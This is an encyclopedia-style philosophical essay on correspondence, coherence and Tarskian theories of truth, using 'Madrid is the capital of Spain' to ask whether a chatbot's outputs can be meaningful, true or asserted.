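# Theories of truth, and whether a language model can understand or assert what is true

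## What can be true, and what a language model is

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it is for a claim to be true. Correspondence theorists say that a true claim fits the facts. Coherence theorists say that it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, and pragmatists say that it is what inquiry would settle on or what works in practice. Deflationists hold that the word "true" is a useful linguistic device and that truth has no hidden nature to explain. These disagreements now extend to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models produce vast numbers of declarative sentences, and most people would call many of them true, but researchers disagree about whether anything in these systems understands, believes or claims what the sentences express.

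Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Anyone with an atlas can confirm the answer, but confirming it doesn't explain what it means for the answer to be true, or exactly which thing is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* makes the same distinction with another example: astrobiologists investigate whether there is life beyond Earth, while philosophers investigate what it means to call it true that there is.

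### Sentences, utterances, beliefs and propositions

A truth-bearer is something that is true or false in its own right, rather than deriving its truth from something else. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, noted that people apply the word "true" to beliefs, sentences and propositions, and he chose sentences largely because they were convenient for a logician.

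The same sentence can be true when one person says it and false when another does. If Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not, "I like chocolate" is true from Jack and false from Jill. Truth can also depend on the date, since "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would become false if Spain moved its capital to Seville. Some philosophers therefore favor utterances as truth bearers, where an utterance is a particular use of a sentence at a time and place. But there are too few utterances to cover everything that can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pack of cards, which has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. Most sentences describing these orders will never be uttered, yet each seems to be true or false. Beliefs have a similar problem. If only beliefs could be true, a world without minds would contain no truths, not even the truth that it had no minds.

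Propositions avoid these troubles. A proposition is what someone says with a declarative sentence, and other people can say the same thing in different words. A Spaniard who says "Madrid es la capital de España" expresses the same proposition that an English speaker expresses with the chatbot's sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines them as the things that different people can believe or doubt in common, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The truth of a proposition also depends less on linguistic convention. If English speakers used "Madrid" as their name for Lisbon, the English sentence would be false, but the proposition it now expresses would still be true.

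Treating propositions as the things that are true or false means accepting abstract objects outside space and time. Some philosophers refuse to accept them, and nobody has given a clear rule for when two sentences express the same proposition. It is also uncertain whether a proposition is simply the meaning of a sentence. Suppose that Smith, in London, sees rain and believes that it is raining, while Ramirez wakes in sunny Madrid and, because of yesterday's forecast, believes that it is raining. They would express their beliefs with the same sentence, which in one sense has the same meaning for both. But Smith's belief is true and Ramirez's is false, so they cannot believe the same proposition.

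For a human speaker, the choice among these bearers seldom makes a practical difference. A clerk in a tourist office believes the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain, picks an English sentence that expresses it, and utters the sentence to a visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes the bearers as closely interconnected in this way, and gives this as the reason philosophers now argue less about them than they did a century ago.

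Whether a chatbot's output can be true may depend on whether truth belongs first to sentences, propositions or beliefs. If it belongs first to sentences of English, the output can be true whatever produced it, provided it counts as such a sentence. If it belongs first to propositions, the output can be true only if it expresses one. Raatikainen, in *Truth and Theories of Truth*, mentions a further possibility, that an utterance is true only because it expresses a true belief or proposition. If expressing a true belief is strictly required, a chatbot without beliefs never produces a truth of its own. Its words would be like scratches on a rock that happened to spell them. On any of these views, whatever is true must be meaningful, in the sense that it presents the world as being some way.

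### Being true and being justified, certain or sincere

People often use "true" as praise for several different merits at once, and for chatbots it pays to keep them apart.

A belief is justified when there are good grounds for it, but good grounds can mislead. Raatikainen gives the example of a criminal case in which all the available evidence points to the guilt of someone who is innocent. The belief that this person is guilty is justified but false. Conversely, there are presumably many truths about the distant past that no one could now justify believing, because all the evidence has perished. A chatbot's answer could also be well supported and false. If Spain moved its capital tomorrow, a model trained on last year's text would still output "Madrid", and an immense body of honestly written text would support that answer.

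Certainty is a degree of confidence. A quiz contestant can be certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia and be wrong, while another who is unsure guesses Canberra and is right. Firm wording in a chatbot's answer therefore would not show that the answer is true, even if it reflected some inner confidence.

People are sincere when they say what they believe. Suppose a man thinks Barcelona is the capital of Spain and, to mislead a tourist, tells her it is Madrid. He is insincere, but what he says is true. So someone can judge the chatbot's sentence true without first deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs.

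### The equivalence schema

Nearly everyone who offers a theory of truth tries to respect one pattern, the equivalence schema:

'p' is true if and only if p.

With the chatbot's sentence in place of p, it reads: "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. The quoted words on the left name a sentence, and the same words on the right are used to describe a city. The result looks empty mainly because the sentence and the statement about it are both in English. A person could fail to know that "Madrid es la capital de España" is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) distinguishes this version, about sentences, from one about propositions: the proposition that p is true if and only if p.

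Tarski held that a definition of truth for a language is adequate only if every instance of the schema for that language follows from it. He defended this test by arguing that anyone whose conception of truth conflicts with the schema must, for some sentence, hold either that it is true although things are not as it describes them, or that it is untrue although they are. Someone who says that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and that Madrid is not the capital of Spain seems to be talking about something other than truth.

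Every theorist therefore has to explain why their account of truth meets this test. A coherence theorist has to explain why the belief that Madrid is the capital fits into the right system of beliefs exactly when Madrid is the capital, and a pragmatist has to explain the same for whatever practical merit truth is supposed to be. But the test does not settle which theory is correct. Tarski thought that realists and idealists could both accept the schema, because it does not specify when anyone is entitled to assert that snow is white. Deflationists think that the schema's instances exhaust the notion of truth, while their opponents want an account of why the instances hold.

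The schema also fits ordinary usage. Tarski reports a survey in which only 15% of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. He says little about how the survey was run, so it at most suggests that people are surer of the schema than of any philosophical interpretation of it.

The schema fails for "This sentence is not true", because it implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski responded by excluding languages that contain their own word for "true". The schema still works for ordinary sentences, such as those about Madrid.

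For machines, a more important limit is that the schema applies only to sentences that already have a meaning. Without a meaning, there is nothing to write on the right-hand side. The schema gives the conditions under which an English sentence is true, but it doesn't determine whether a chatbot's output is a meaningful English sentence or only looks like one.

### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

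A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a compact account of how it works. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any run of tokens the network computes how probable each possible next token is:

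P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

In training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. To generate text, the program chooses a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network on the longer sequence. After "The capital of Spain is", a trained model gives "Madrid" a high probability because people have often written it there.

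The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector using the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets information about "class" affect how the network processes "it". The intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. Researchers get much of their evidence about what, if anything, a model represents by recording these activations and by altering them to see how the output changes.

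Training on next-token prediction alone, often on trillions of words, yields a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", it might continue with the answer, or with "What is the capital of Portugal?", because its training text includes quizzes. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further on sample exchanges that show the form of a helpful reply. People then rank alternative responses, and another round of training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train this on tasks whose results a program can check, such as calculations with known answers or code that has to pass a test. The written steps are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear to be, because, as Millière and Buckner note, their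 logical validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

Users interact with this further-trained model together with the prompts and tools a company has put around it. A search tool, for instance, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the next token can depend on something a journalist wrote this morning as well as on weights the developers fixed months ago.

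These stages differ in how the facts about Spain can affect the output. In the first, the error measures how far the model's prediction is from the training text. If the training documents had all named Seville as the capital, training would have pushed the weights towards "Seville", and nothing in the procedure would have corrected this. At later stages, a human rater who knows some geography or an automatic check against a correct list of capitals can mark "Seville" down, and a search result can correct an outdated answer. Answerability, as used here, is the degree to which a mismatch between an output and the facts can change what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. It varies because raters make mistakes and web pages go out of date.

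An argument about base models may therefore fail for chatbots. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict tokens. This inference leaves out the later training, and a training objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does. They also reject the idea that a model is a giant table of stored replies, since models have been shown to produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The Madrid sentence is not evidence of this, because it must occur many times in the training data and a model could produce it by simple recall.

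### Four questions about one answer

Disputes over whether a chatbot "understands" its answer tend to bundle together questions that need separate treatment:

1. Are any of the model's internal states about Madrid or Spain? Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality.
2. Does the sentence that it outputs mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
3. Does the model believe that Madrid is the capital, in a way that tracks the truth?
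4. Does the chatbot, or anyone else, assert it, that is, put it forward as true?

Even if a language model had internal states about Madrid, those states would not on their own settle what its words mean. A woman who is thinking of Madrid might say, by a slip of the tongue, "Lisbon is the capital of Spain." Her sentence is still about Lisbon, because the shared usage of English speakers settles what "Lisbon" means.

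Meaningful sentences often come from things that have no beliefs, such as phrasebooks. Borg, one of the philosophers Millière and Buckner survey, takes roughly this view of language models. On this view, their outputs get meaning from the linguistic community, but the models lack the original intentionality that understanding would require, which is the capacity to be about something without depending on an interpreter. A model may also represent things internally without having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models represent things, but hesitate to say they have beliefs because their answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

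Assertion is something a speaker does, so a person can believe something without asserting it. A teacher who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain may write "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on the board as an example of the verb "to be". She believes the sentence, but she is not telling the class anything about Spain.

Cappelen and Dever don't accept this order of inquiry. They begin near the end of the list, with the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering makes sense only given beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a chatbot answers also justifies us in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. If they are right, the four questions remain distinct, but evidence for a yes to a later question also supports a yes to the earlier ones. Their argument depends on taking "the chatbot answered" literally, and a sceptic will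 say that whether chatbots literally answer is already in dispute.

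## Correspondence theories of truth

Correspondence theorists hold that a sentence or belief is true when it stands in the right relation to some part of the world. Most people would similarly explain why "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true by pointing to something about Spain. Philosophers took some version of this view for granted for centuries, and Descartes thought the idea too clear for anyone to be ignorant of it. The view is still the most popular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports a 2009 survey of philosophers in 99 leading departments, in which 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.8% towards deflationism, and 6.9% towards defining truth through notions such as evidence or justification. Correspondence theorists agree much less about what the relation is and which parts of the world it involves.

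### Facts, structure and conventions

G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell gave the theory its standard modern form, but they had rejected it at first. Until about 1910 they held that a true proposition is a fact, rather than something that corresponds to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they changed their minds because of false propositions. On their view, a false proposition would have to be something just like a fact, except false, and they could not see how the world could contain such a thing without making the proposition true. They therefore gave up propositions and applied truth to beliefs instead. Russell (1912), in *What Is Truth?*, wrote that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and false when there is none. Moore's definition is almost the same.

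Correspondence theories also have to explain false beliefs. In *Russell's Objection to a Simple Correspondence Theory*, Lee illustrates Russell's reasoning with Jill, who believes that Paul is dead when he is alive. There is no such thing as Paul's being dead for her mind to be related to, so believing cannot be a relation between a mind and a fact. Russell proposed instead that believing relates a mind to several things separately, here Paul and the property of being dead. Jill's belief would be true if Paul had that property. Other correspondence theorists give each belief a single object, a state of affairs, and call the belief true if that state of affairs obtains. They have to accept that there is such a thing as Paul's being dead, although it does not obtain.

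A fact is more than a collection of parts. Ana can love Ben without Ben loving Ana, even though the two facts would have the same parts. Many theorists therefore explain correspondence as shared structure. In the Madrid sentence, "Madrid" matches the city, "Spain" matches the country and "is the capital of" matches a relation, and the words have the same arrangement as the things. This also answers Berkeley's objection that an idea can resemble only another idea. The sentence can share a structure with a fact about a city without looking like the city, much as a seating plan shares a structure with the guests around a table.

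Wittgenstein worked out a strict version in the *Tractatus* (1921). The simplest sentences picture the simplest facts by sharing their structure, but "not", "and" and "or" stand for nothing. Truth tables show whether a complex sentence is true, given the truth or falsity of the simple sentences inside it. The fact about Madrid is therefore enough to make "Madrid is the capital of Spain or Seville is the capital of Spain" true, without a special either-or fact. Russell defended a similar view in 1918 and told his audience not to look around the world for an object called "or". Neither settled which sentences are the simplest.

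J. L. Austin argued in 1950 that philosophers who looked for a structure shared by statements and the world were reading features of language into the world. On his account, conventions link a statement both to a particular situation and to a type of situation, and the statement is true if the situation is of that type. When a woman at a bus stop says "The bus is late", one set of conventions ties her statement to what is happening at that stop, and another ties her words to situations in which a bus is late. Nothing at the bus stop has to be arranged like her sentence. Critics reply that nobody could learn a separate convention for every statement. People understand new sentences because they know the words and how to combine them, so an account of truth has to cover the parts of sentences.

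Truthmaker theorists keep the idea that something in the world accounts for each truth, but they drop the demand for a one-to-one match. Their principle is:

If p, then there is some x such that, necessarily, if x exists, then p.

The fact that Ana lives in Madrid makes both "Ana lives in Madrid" and "Someone lives in Madrid" true. The fact that Ben lives there is also a truthmaker for the second sentence. The city alone could not make it true that Madrid is a capital, since Madrid could exist without being one. For this sort of reason, David Armstrong argued that truthmakers are facts, though others prefer events or particular qualities, such as the whiteness of one wall. The truthmaker principle does not define truth, because defining a truth as whatever something makes true would be circular. Philosophers use the principle mainly to work out what must exist if the claims they accept are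 true.

### Tarski's definition on a small scale

Tarski showed how to define truth from the parts of sentences upwards, without mentioning facts. Take a tiny language with two names, "Madrid" and "Lisbon", and two predicates, "is the capital of Spain" and "is in Portugal". Each predicate counts as one unbroken expression. The language also has "not", which goes in front of a sentence, and "and", which joins two sentences. Its definition of truth has these clauses:

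- Reference: "Madrid" refers to Madrid, and "Lisbon" refers to Lisbon.
- Satisfaction: an object satisfies "is the capital of Spain" if and only if it is the capital of Spain, and it satisfies "is in Portugal" if and only if it is in Portugal.
- Simple sentences: a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
- "Not": "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
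- "And": "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

The instance of the equivalence schema for the chatbot's sentence follows in three steps:

1. By the clause for simple sentences, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if the object that "Madrid" refers to satisfies "is the capital of Spain".
2. "Madrid" refers to Madrid, so the sentence is true if and only if Madrid satisfies "is the capital of Spain".
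3. Madrid satisfies that predicate if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. So "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain.

Someone could carry out this derivation without knowing any geography. It gives the sentence's truth condition, and Spain determines whether the condition holds.

The same method handles longer sentences. "Not Lisbon is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" is not true, and so if and only if Lisbon is not the capital of Spain. The language has only four simple sentences, but "not" and "and" generate infinitely many more. The clauses yield the right instance of the schema for every sentence, so the definition passes Tarski's test of adequacy. Satisfaction becomes necessary once the language contains "everything". "Everything is in Portugal" is true if and only if every object satisfies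 "is in Portugal", and this condition covers even objects that have no names.

Many philosophers have seen Tarski's theory as a correspondence theory without facts, since it makes truth depend on relations between words and things. In 1972 Hartry Field complained that Tarski had not explained those relations. Tarski's clauses for names amount to a list. In Raatikainen's example for German, a name denotes a thing if the name is "Frankreich" and the thing is France, or the name is "Köln" and the thing is Cologne, and so on through the vocabulary. Such a list can be accurate and still leave out what the pairs have in common, just as a table of countries and their capitals leaves out what makes a city a capital.

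Field wanted a physical explanation of reference, probably a causal one. On such an account, "Madrid" refers to Madrid because of how speakers' use of the name connects with the city. Michael Devitt later argued that replacing Tarski's lists with a substantial theory of reference would yield a genuine correspondence theory. Davidson thought nothing was missing, since he regarded reference and satisfaction as theoretical constructs that need no explanation, causal or otherwise.

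Field himself found a problem with explaining truth in terms of reference. Newton had no way to distinguish what physicists now call rest mass from relativistic mass, and his word "mass" plausibly did not refer determinately to either. But if he said that the earth has more mass than the moon, what he said was surely true.

Critics who find correspondence mysterious are raising a problem about how any word or thought can be about anything. Moore, in *Some Main Problems of Philosophy*, thought that people know the relation between a belief and the fact it corresponds to perfectly well, even if they cannot define it. This view may be good enough for everyday talk about human beliefs, but it gives little guidance about an unfamiliar case such as a language model, where people disagree about whether the relation exists at all.

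### Negative and general truths

*Truth, correspondence theory of* (Rasmussen, 2018) uses the example that there are no hobbits. This is true, but it is hard to see which part of the world it corresponds to. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts, and several recent philosophers defend them. Armstrong rejected them and instead proposed a single higher-order fact, that the positive facts are all the facts there are. If the existence of a hobbit is not among those positive facts, there are no hobbits.

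General truths raise a similar problem. Wittgenstein wanted to treat "Every city in Spain has a mayor" as a long conjunction with one part for each city. But the conjunction leaves out the fact that those are all the cities. If Spain had one more city, and it had no mayor, the conjunction would still be true but the general claim would be false. This is one reason Russell and Armstrong accepted general facts.

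Another option is to let some truths hold because a fact is absent. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell repeats a definition on which a belief is like a picture accompanied by a feeling of "yes" or "no". If the feeling is "no", the belief is true when no fact resembles the picture in the right way. Tarski's clause for "not" has the same effect without mentioning pictures or feelings. On this view, some truths have no truthmaker, but that seems acceptable. A world without hobbits differs from a world with them, so the truth that there are no hobbits still depends on how the world is, even if no particular thing makes it true.

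Truth is harder to define for claims about what would have happened. "If Philip II had kept his court in Toledo, Madrid would be a small town today" may well be true, but its truth doesn't follow from whether its two halves are true. Neither truth tables nor Tarski's simple clauses deal with such a sentence, and nobody knows whether a definition in this style can cover every kind of sentence.

### The slingshot argument

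Davidson argued in 1969 that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. If so, it would be pointless to explain the truth of the Madrid sentence by its corresponding to a fact, since it would correspond equally to the fact that snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* presents the reasoning through four sentences. With the Madrid example they are:

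1. Madrid is the capital of Spain.
2. The thing that is Socrates and is such that Madrid is the capital of Spain = the thing that is Socrates.
3. The thing that is Socrates and is such that snow is white = the thing that is Socrates.
4. Snow is white.

The long description in sentence 2 picks out Socrates if Madrid is the capital of Spain, and picks out nothing otherwise. The argument needs four premises:

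- Logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact.
- Sentence 1 is logically equivalent to sentence 2, and sentence 3 is logically equivalent to sentence 4.
- Swapping one description for another that picks out the same thing does not change which fact a sentence corresponds to.
- The long descriptions in sentences 2 and 3 both pick out Socrates, because Madrid is the capital of Spain and snow is white.

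Sentences 1 and 2 are logically equivalent, so they correspond to the same fact. Swapping one long description for the other turns sentence 2 into sentence 3, which is logically equivalent to sentence 4. Neither step changes the fact, so all four sentences correspond to the same one. The argument also works with any other truth in place of "snow is white", so every truth corresponds to one enormous fact.

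John Searle denies that logically equivalent sentences must correspond to the same fact, as do Jon Barwise and John Perry. Socrates has nothing to do with which city is the capital of Spain, so a fact that includes him is different from the fact about Spain's capital. On this view, philosophers cannot identify a fact by listing the possible circumstances in which it would hold, because two facts could hold in exactly the same circumstances. Barry Taylor instead questions whether sentences 1 and 2 are logically equivalent, and defends a narrower notion of equivalence under which they are not.

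Others object to swapping descriptions because, on Russell's analysis, a description does not work like a name. "John's favorite philosopher is Socrates" means, roughly, that exactly one person is John's favorite philosopher and that this person is Socrates. That seems to be partly a fact about John's tastes, whereas "Socrates is Socrates" has nothing to do with John, even if Socrates is his favorite.

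This second reply also applies to a version of the argument that Kurt Gödel sketched in 1944. The encyclopedia's supplement on truth values, also called *The Slingshot Argument*, explains that Gödel's version does not need the general premise about logical equivalence. He assumed only that a sentence like "Socrates is wise" stands for the same thing as "Socrates is the thing that is Socrates and is wise". But his argument still swaps descriptions, and anyone who thinks that facts have parts has a reason to resist the swap, since different descriptions can bring in different properties. The slingshot therefore rules out a careless theory of facts but not every theory of facts, and it does not affect an account like Tarski's that does without them.

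### Morality and mathematics

Many people who think that "Torturing children is wrong" is true are reluctant to say that the world contains moral facts. Mathematics raises a similar problem, since 7 is prime but nothing in the physical world seems to make it so. A correspondence theorist has four ways to respond. She can deny that such sentences are true or false, and treat moral claims as disguised commands or expressions of feeling. She can say that they are all false. She can look for less puzzling facts that make them true, such as facts about social behavior for morality, or about what follows from accepted axioms for arithmetic. Or she can accept moral facts and numbers as part of reality.

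Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, conclude that different properties make claims true in different areas. Claims about physical things might be true by correspondence, for example, and claims about ethics by some kind of coherence. This view, called pluralism, has trouble with arguments that combine claims from different areas. "Lying is wrong" and "The minister lied" together imply that the minister did something wrong. A valid argument preserves truth, so a pluralist has to say what kind of truth this one preserves when one premise is about ethics and the other is about an event.

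None of this undermines the correspondence account of the Madrid sentence. Being a capital is partly a matter of law and custom, but facts can depend on people. Kirkham (1998) points out in *The common essence of correspondence theories* that McTaggart combined a correspondence theory with the view that facts depend on minds.

### Comparing a belief with reality

Perhaps the most influential objection to correspondence theories is that nobody can step outside their own mind to compare a belief with reality. Proponents argue that if truth were correspondence, knowing anything would require this comparison, so nobody would know anything. They conclude that truth must be something else, since people plainly do know things.

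Correspondence theorists can reply that the theory defines truth and offers no test for it. Water is H2O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew any chemistry. Similarly, someone can learn that Madrid is the capital of Spain by asking a reliable Spaniard, without examining a correspondence relation. Knowledge requires that the belief correspond to the facts and that the person have good grounds for it, but not that she check the correspondence separately.

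The objection would also count against the theories it is usually used to support. Blanshard thought it favored a coherence theory, but checking that one belief coheres with everything else a person believes is hardly easier than finding out whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. A real question remains about how anyone gets good grounds for beliefs about the world, but everyone has to answer it as part of a theory of knowledge, not only correspondence theorists.

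### A true sentence from a text predictor

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modest defense of correspondence that splits the truth of a sentence into two conditions. The chatbot's sentence is true if it means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and Madrid is in fact the capital of Spain. Neither condition concerns how the sentence was produced. Russell held, in a passage Anker quotes, that the condition for a belief's truth generally involves no mind, only the things the belief is about. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he adds that the relevant fact may lie outside the believer's experience.

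On a correspondence theory, a sentence can be true even if whatever produced it never compared it with the facts. So even if a base model's training compared its predictions only with more text, it does not follow that the model cannot produce truths. For chatbots, the premise itself is doubtful, because they also have human raters and search tools. Arguing that a system trained only on text cannot produce truths repeats the comparison objection's mistake of confusing what makes something true with how anyone checks it.

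The conclusion also leads to a contradiction. If every output were false because it came from text prediction, then "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" would both be false whenever a model produced them. But by the clause for "not", the second sentence is true if the first is false, so it would be both true and false.

One version of the correspondence theory does make truth depend on minds. Moore (1927) and Armstrong (1973) held that belief states are what correspond to facts, and that a proposition is true only if it is the content of a belief that corresponds to a fact. The Madrid proposition meets this condition because millions of people believe it. If a model's sentence expressed a proposition that nobody had ever believed, the proposition would not be true on this view unless the model believed it. Most philosophers who treat propositions as the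 bearers of truth reject the view because it rules out truths that nobody believes.

A sceptic would do better to argue that the model's outputs are neither true nor false because they don't mean anything. The correspondence theory cannot rule this out. Tarski's derivation assumed that "Madrid" refers to Madrid, and Field objected that nobody had explained what makes it refer to the city. If reference depends on a causal connection with the city, the model's use of "Madrid" refers to it only if a connection through other people's writing is good enough.

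Correspondence also leaves open whether a true output is more than luck. A program that picked a Spanish city at random and added "is the capital of Spain" would sometimes produce the chatbot's sentence. If the words mean the same in both cases, the program's sentence is as true as the chatbot's, even though the program is not a reliable way to find the capital.

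## Coherence theories of truth

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. They explain the truth of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" by pointing to other beliefs people hold, for example that the Spanish parliament meets in Madrid and that foreign governments keep their embassies there. On this theory, truth is a relation between beliefs, so a true belief does not have to match anything outside the system.

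### Which beliefs count, and what coherence demands

To complete the definition, a theorist must say how the beliefs have to fit together and whose beliefs they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes several options for each.

The weakest kind of coherence is consistency, which is not enough to define truth. Suppose nobody has any belief about how many pigeons are in Madrid's Plaza Mayor now. "The number is even" and "The number is odd" are then each consistent with everything people believe. If consistency were enough, both would be true, which is impossible. Some theorists therefore require that a true proposition follow from other members of the system. The idealists wanted more, and on one reading they required every part of the system to entail the rest. F. H. Bradley's version, as the encyclopedia describes it, requires mutual explanatory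 support. For example, the belief that the government sits in Madrid helps explain why the embassies are there, and the location of the embassies supports the belief about the government.

Coherence theorists disagree about whose beliefs a proposition must cohere with to be true. James Young chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people now believe. Hilary Putnam chose what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry, and some idealists seem to have chosen what an omniscient being would believe. The choice affects logic, because on Young's and Putnam's versions some propositions are neither true nor false if the system supports neither them nor anything contrary to them.

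### Who held the theory

Textbooks usually name Bradley and Harold Joachim in Britain and Brand Blanshard in America as coherence theorists. All three were idealists, who saw little or no gap between thought and the world it is about. If reality is something like a system of beliefs, there is nothing outside that system for a belief to correspond to.

Joachim wrote in 1906 that truth is the "systematic coherence which is the character of a significant whole". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that only the complete truth about everything was fully true, and that a single judgment, such as that Madrid is the capital of Spain, was true to a degree. Bradley went further and held that every judgment distorts reality by cutting it into pieces, so even a single judgment about everything would not be fully true unless it became the reality it described. Candlish and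 Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, conclude that the idealists held an identity theory, on which a truth is identical with reality. The idealists connected truth with coherence only because they thought reality was coherent. On this account, Russell invented the textbook coherence theory in 1907 while attacking Joachim.

*The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* makes the broader claim that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view. That may be right about the idealists, but Young has defended something very close to the textbook theory, so it is not just a straw man.

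Otto Neurath, one of the logical positivists, a group of philosophers who took science as their model, accepted the coherence theory for a different reason. He and Carl Hempel argued that people cannot compare a statement with the facts independently of their beliefs. This is the comparison objection to correspondence again, and the same reply applies.

### Coherence as evidence

A historian might date an unsigned letter by comparing it with other letters, a ship's log and the price of the paper. If they all agree on 1807, she has good evidence for that date. Nearly everyone treats coherence as evidence of truth in this sense. A coherence theory of truth makes the much stronger claim that the agreement is what makes the date correct, which the historian can reject while still accepting the evidence.

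Blanshard argued that if coherence is the test of truth, truth must itself be coherence. If truth were correspondence, he said, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match reality, and then coherence would be no test. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. The historian's test is a good one that sometimes fails, as one would expect if truth and evidence are different things. Donald Davidson likewise held that coherence with a person's other beliefs is a good sign that a belief corresponds to the facts.

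### Bishop Stubbs

Russell's best-known objection to coherence theories is that false propositions can also form a coherent set. Such a set could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", a false claim about William Stubbs, a respectable Anglican bishop. A novelist could invent a victim, a trial and a hangman's diary that are all consistent with it. If coherence with some set were enough for truth, it would be true that Stubbs was hanged.

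The coherentist's better reply is that nobody believes the novelist's set of propositions, and coherentists defined truth as coherence with a system of beliefs, not with just any set of propositions. A coherentist can't answer that the novelist's set fails to match the facts, because that appeals to correspondence. Saying that the true system is the largest or the simplest doesn't help either, since the false one could be just as large and simple.

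Ralph Walker found a difficulty in this reply. It depends on it being true that people believe the favored set, S, and Walker asks what that truth consists in. If it consists in the coherence of "People believe S" with some set, the novelist can add "People believe that Stubbs was hanged" to the story, then "People believe that people believe it", and so on without end. Coherence alone will therefore never distinguish S from the fiction. If it is instead simply a fact that people believe S, then at least one truth seems to consist in a fact rather than in coherence.

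Coherentists reply that they can accept that people believe S and still hold that the truth of "People believe S" consists in its coherence with S. They add that an endless series of such questions is harmless, since correspondence theorists face one too. On the correspondence theory, "This belief corresponds to a fact" is true only if it also corresponds to a fact.

They are right that the series is harmless. But only a fact about people's minds now rules out the novelist's set, and the coherentist denies that this fact makes the sentence about their minds true. It is hard to see why facts about what people believe should have this role when facts about how Stubbs died do not. In a 1907 passage that Candlish and Damnjanovic quote, Russell similarly complained that coherentists need a more ordinary notion of truth to build their system, and that their theory cannot explain this notion.

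### Truths that nobody believes

Jane Austen either wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she didn't. No one's beliefs settle whether she did, and probably none ever will. Most people would still say there is a truth about it. Coherentists who appeal to the beliefs of an omniscient being can agree, but other coherentists have to say there is no truth about it.

Coherence theorists answer that the objection assumes that a proposition can be true without cohering with anyone's beliefs, which they deny. Young defends this denial by arguing that a sentence's truth conditions are the conditions in which speakers make a practice of asserting it. Speakers can follow such a practice only in conditions they can recognize, and all they can recognize is whether the sentence coheres with their other beliefs. An opponent therefore has to find a fault in this argument, and there may be one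 in its first step. People learn what "ten" and "sentence" mean from cases they can check, and they then seem able to understand a claim about a case that nobody can check.

Colin McGinn raised a related problem using the equivalence schema. If "Snow falls" is true exactly when the belief that snow falls coheres with other beliefs, and also true exactly when snow falls, then snow falls exactly when the belief coheres. The weather would appear to depend on what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on the coherentist's behalf that the schema doesn't identify what makes a sentence true, so nothing follows about what causes snow. This reply removes the dependence, but it still implies that snow falls exactly when the belief coheres, which is implausible. Snow fell before anyone had beliefs. Present-day beliefs about ancient climates may cover some of those snowfalls,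 but many others left no trace.

### Three things called coherence

Critics often say that language models produce coherence rather than truth. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, call the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, a "coherence engine". They argue that training a model to predict text does nothing to separate fact from plausible fiction. In their example, a model places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because the words often occur together, but it has no further grasp of how the men and the city were related. Where the training text is thin, the model fills the gap with whatever continues the pattern, such as a biography of a scholar who never existed. They use this to explain why chatbots make false statements, and disagree with OpenAI's explanation that developers reward guessing.

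A coherence theorist about truth would find the slogan odd, since on that theory coherence of the right kind is truth. The slogan makes sense only because "coherence" can mean at least three things:

- Fluent text, in which each sentence follows naturally from the one before.
- Fit with the statistics of a corpus, the body of text used for training.
- Logical consistency among a model's answers to different questions.

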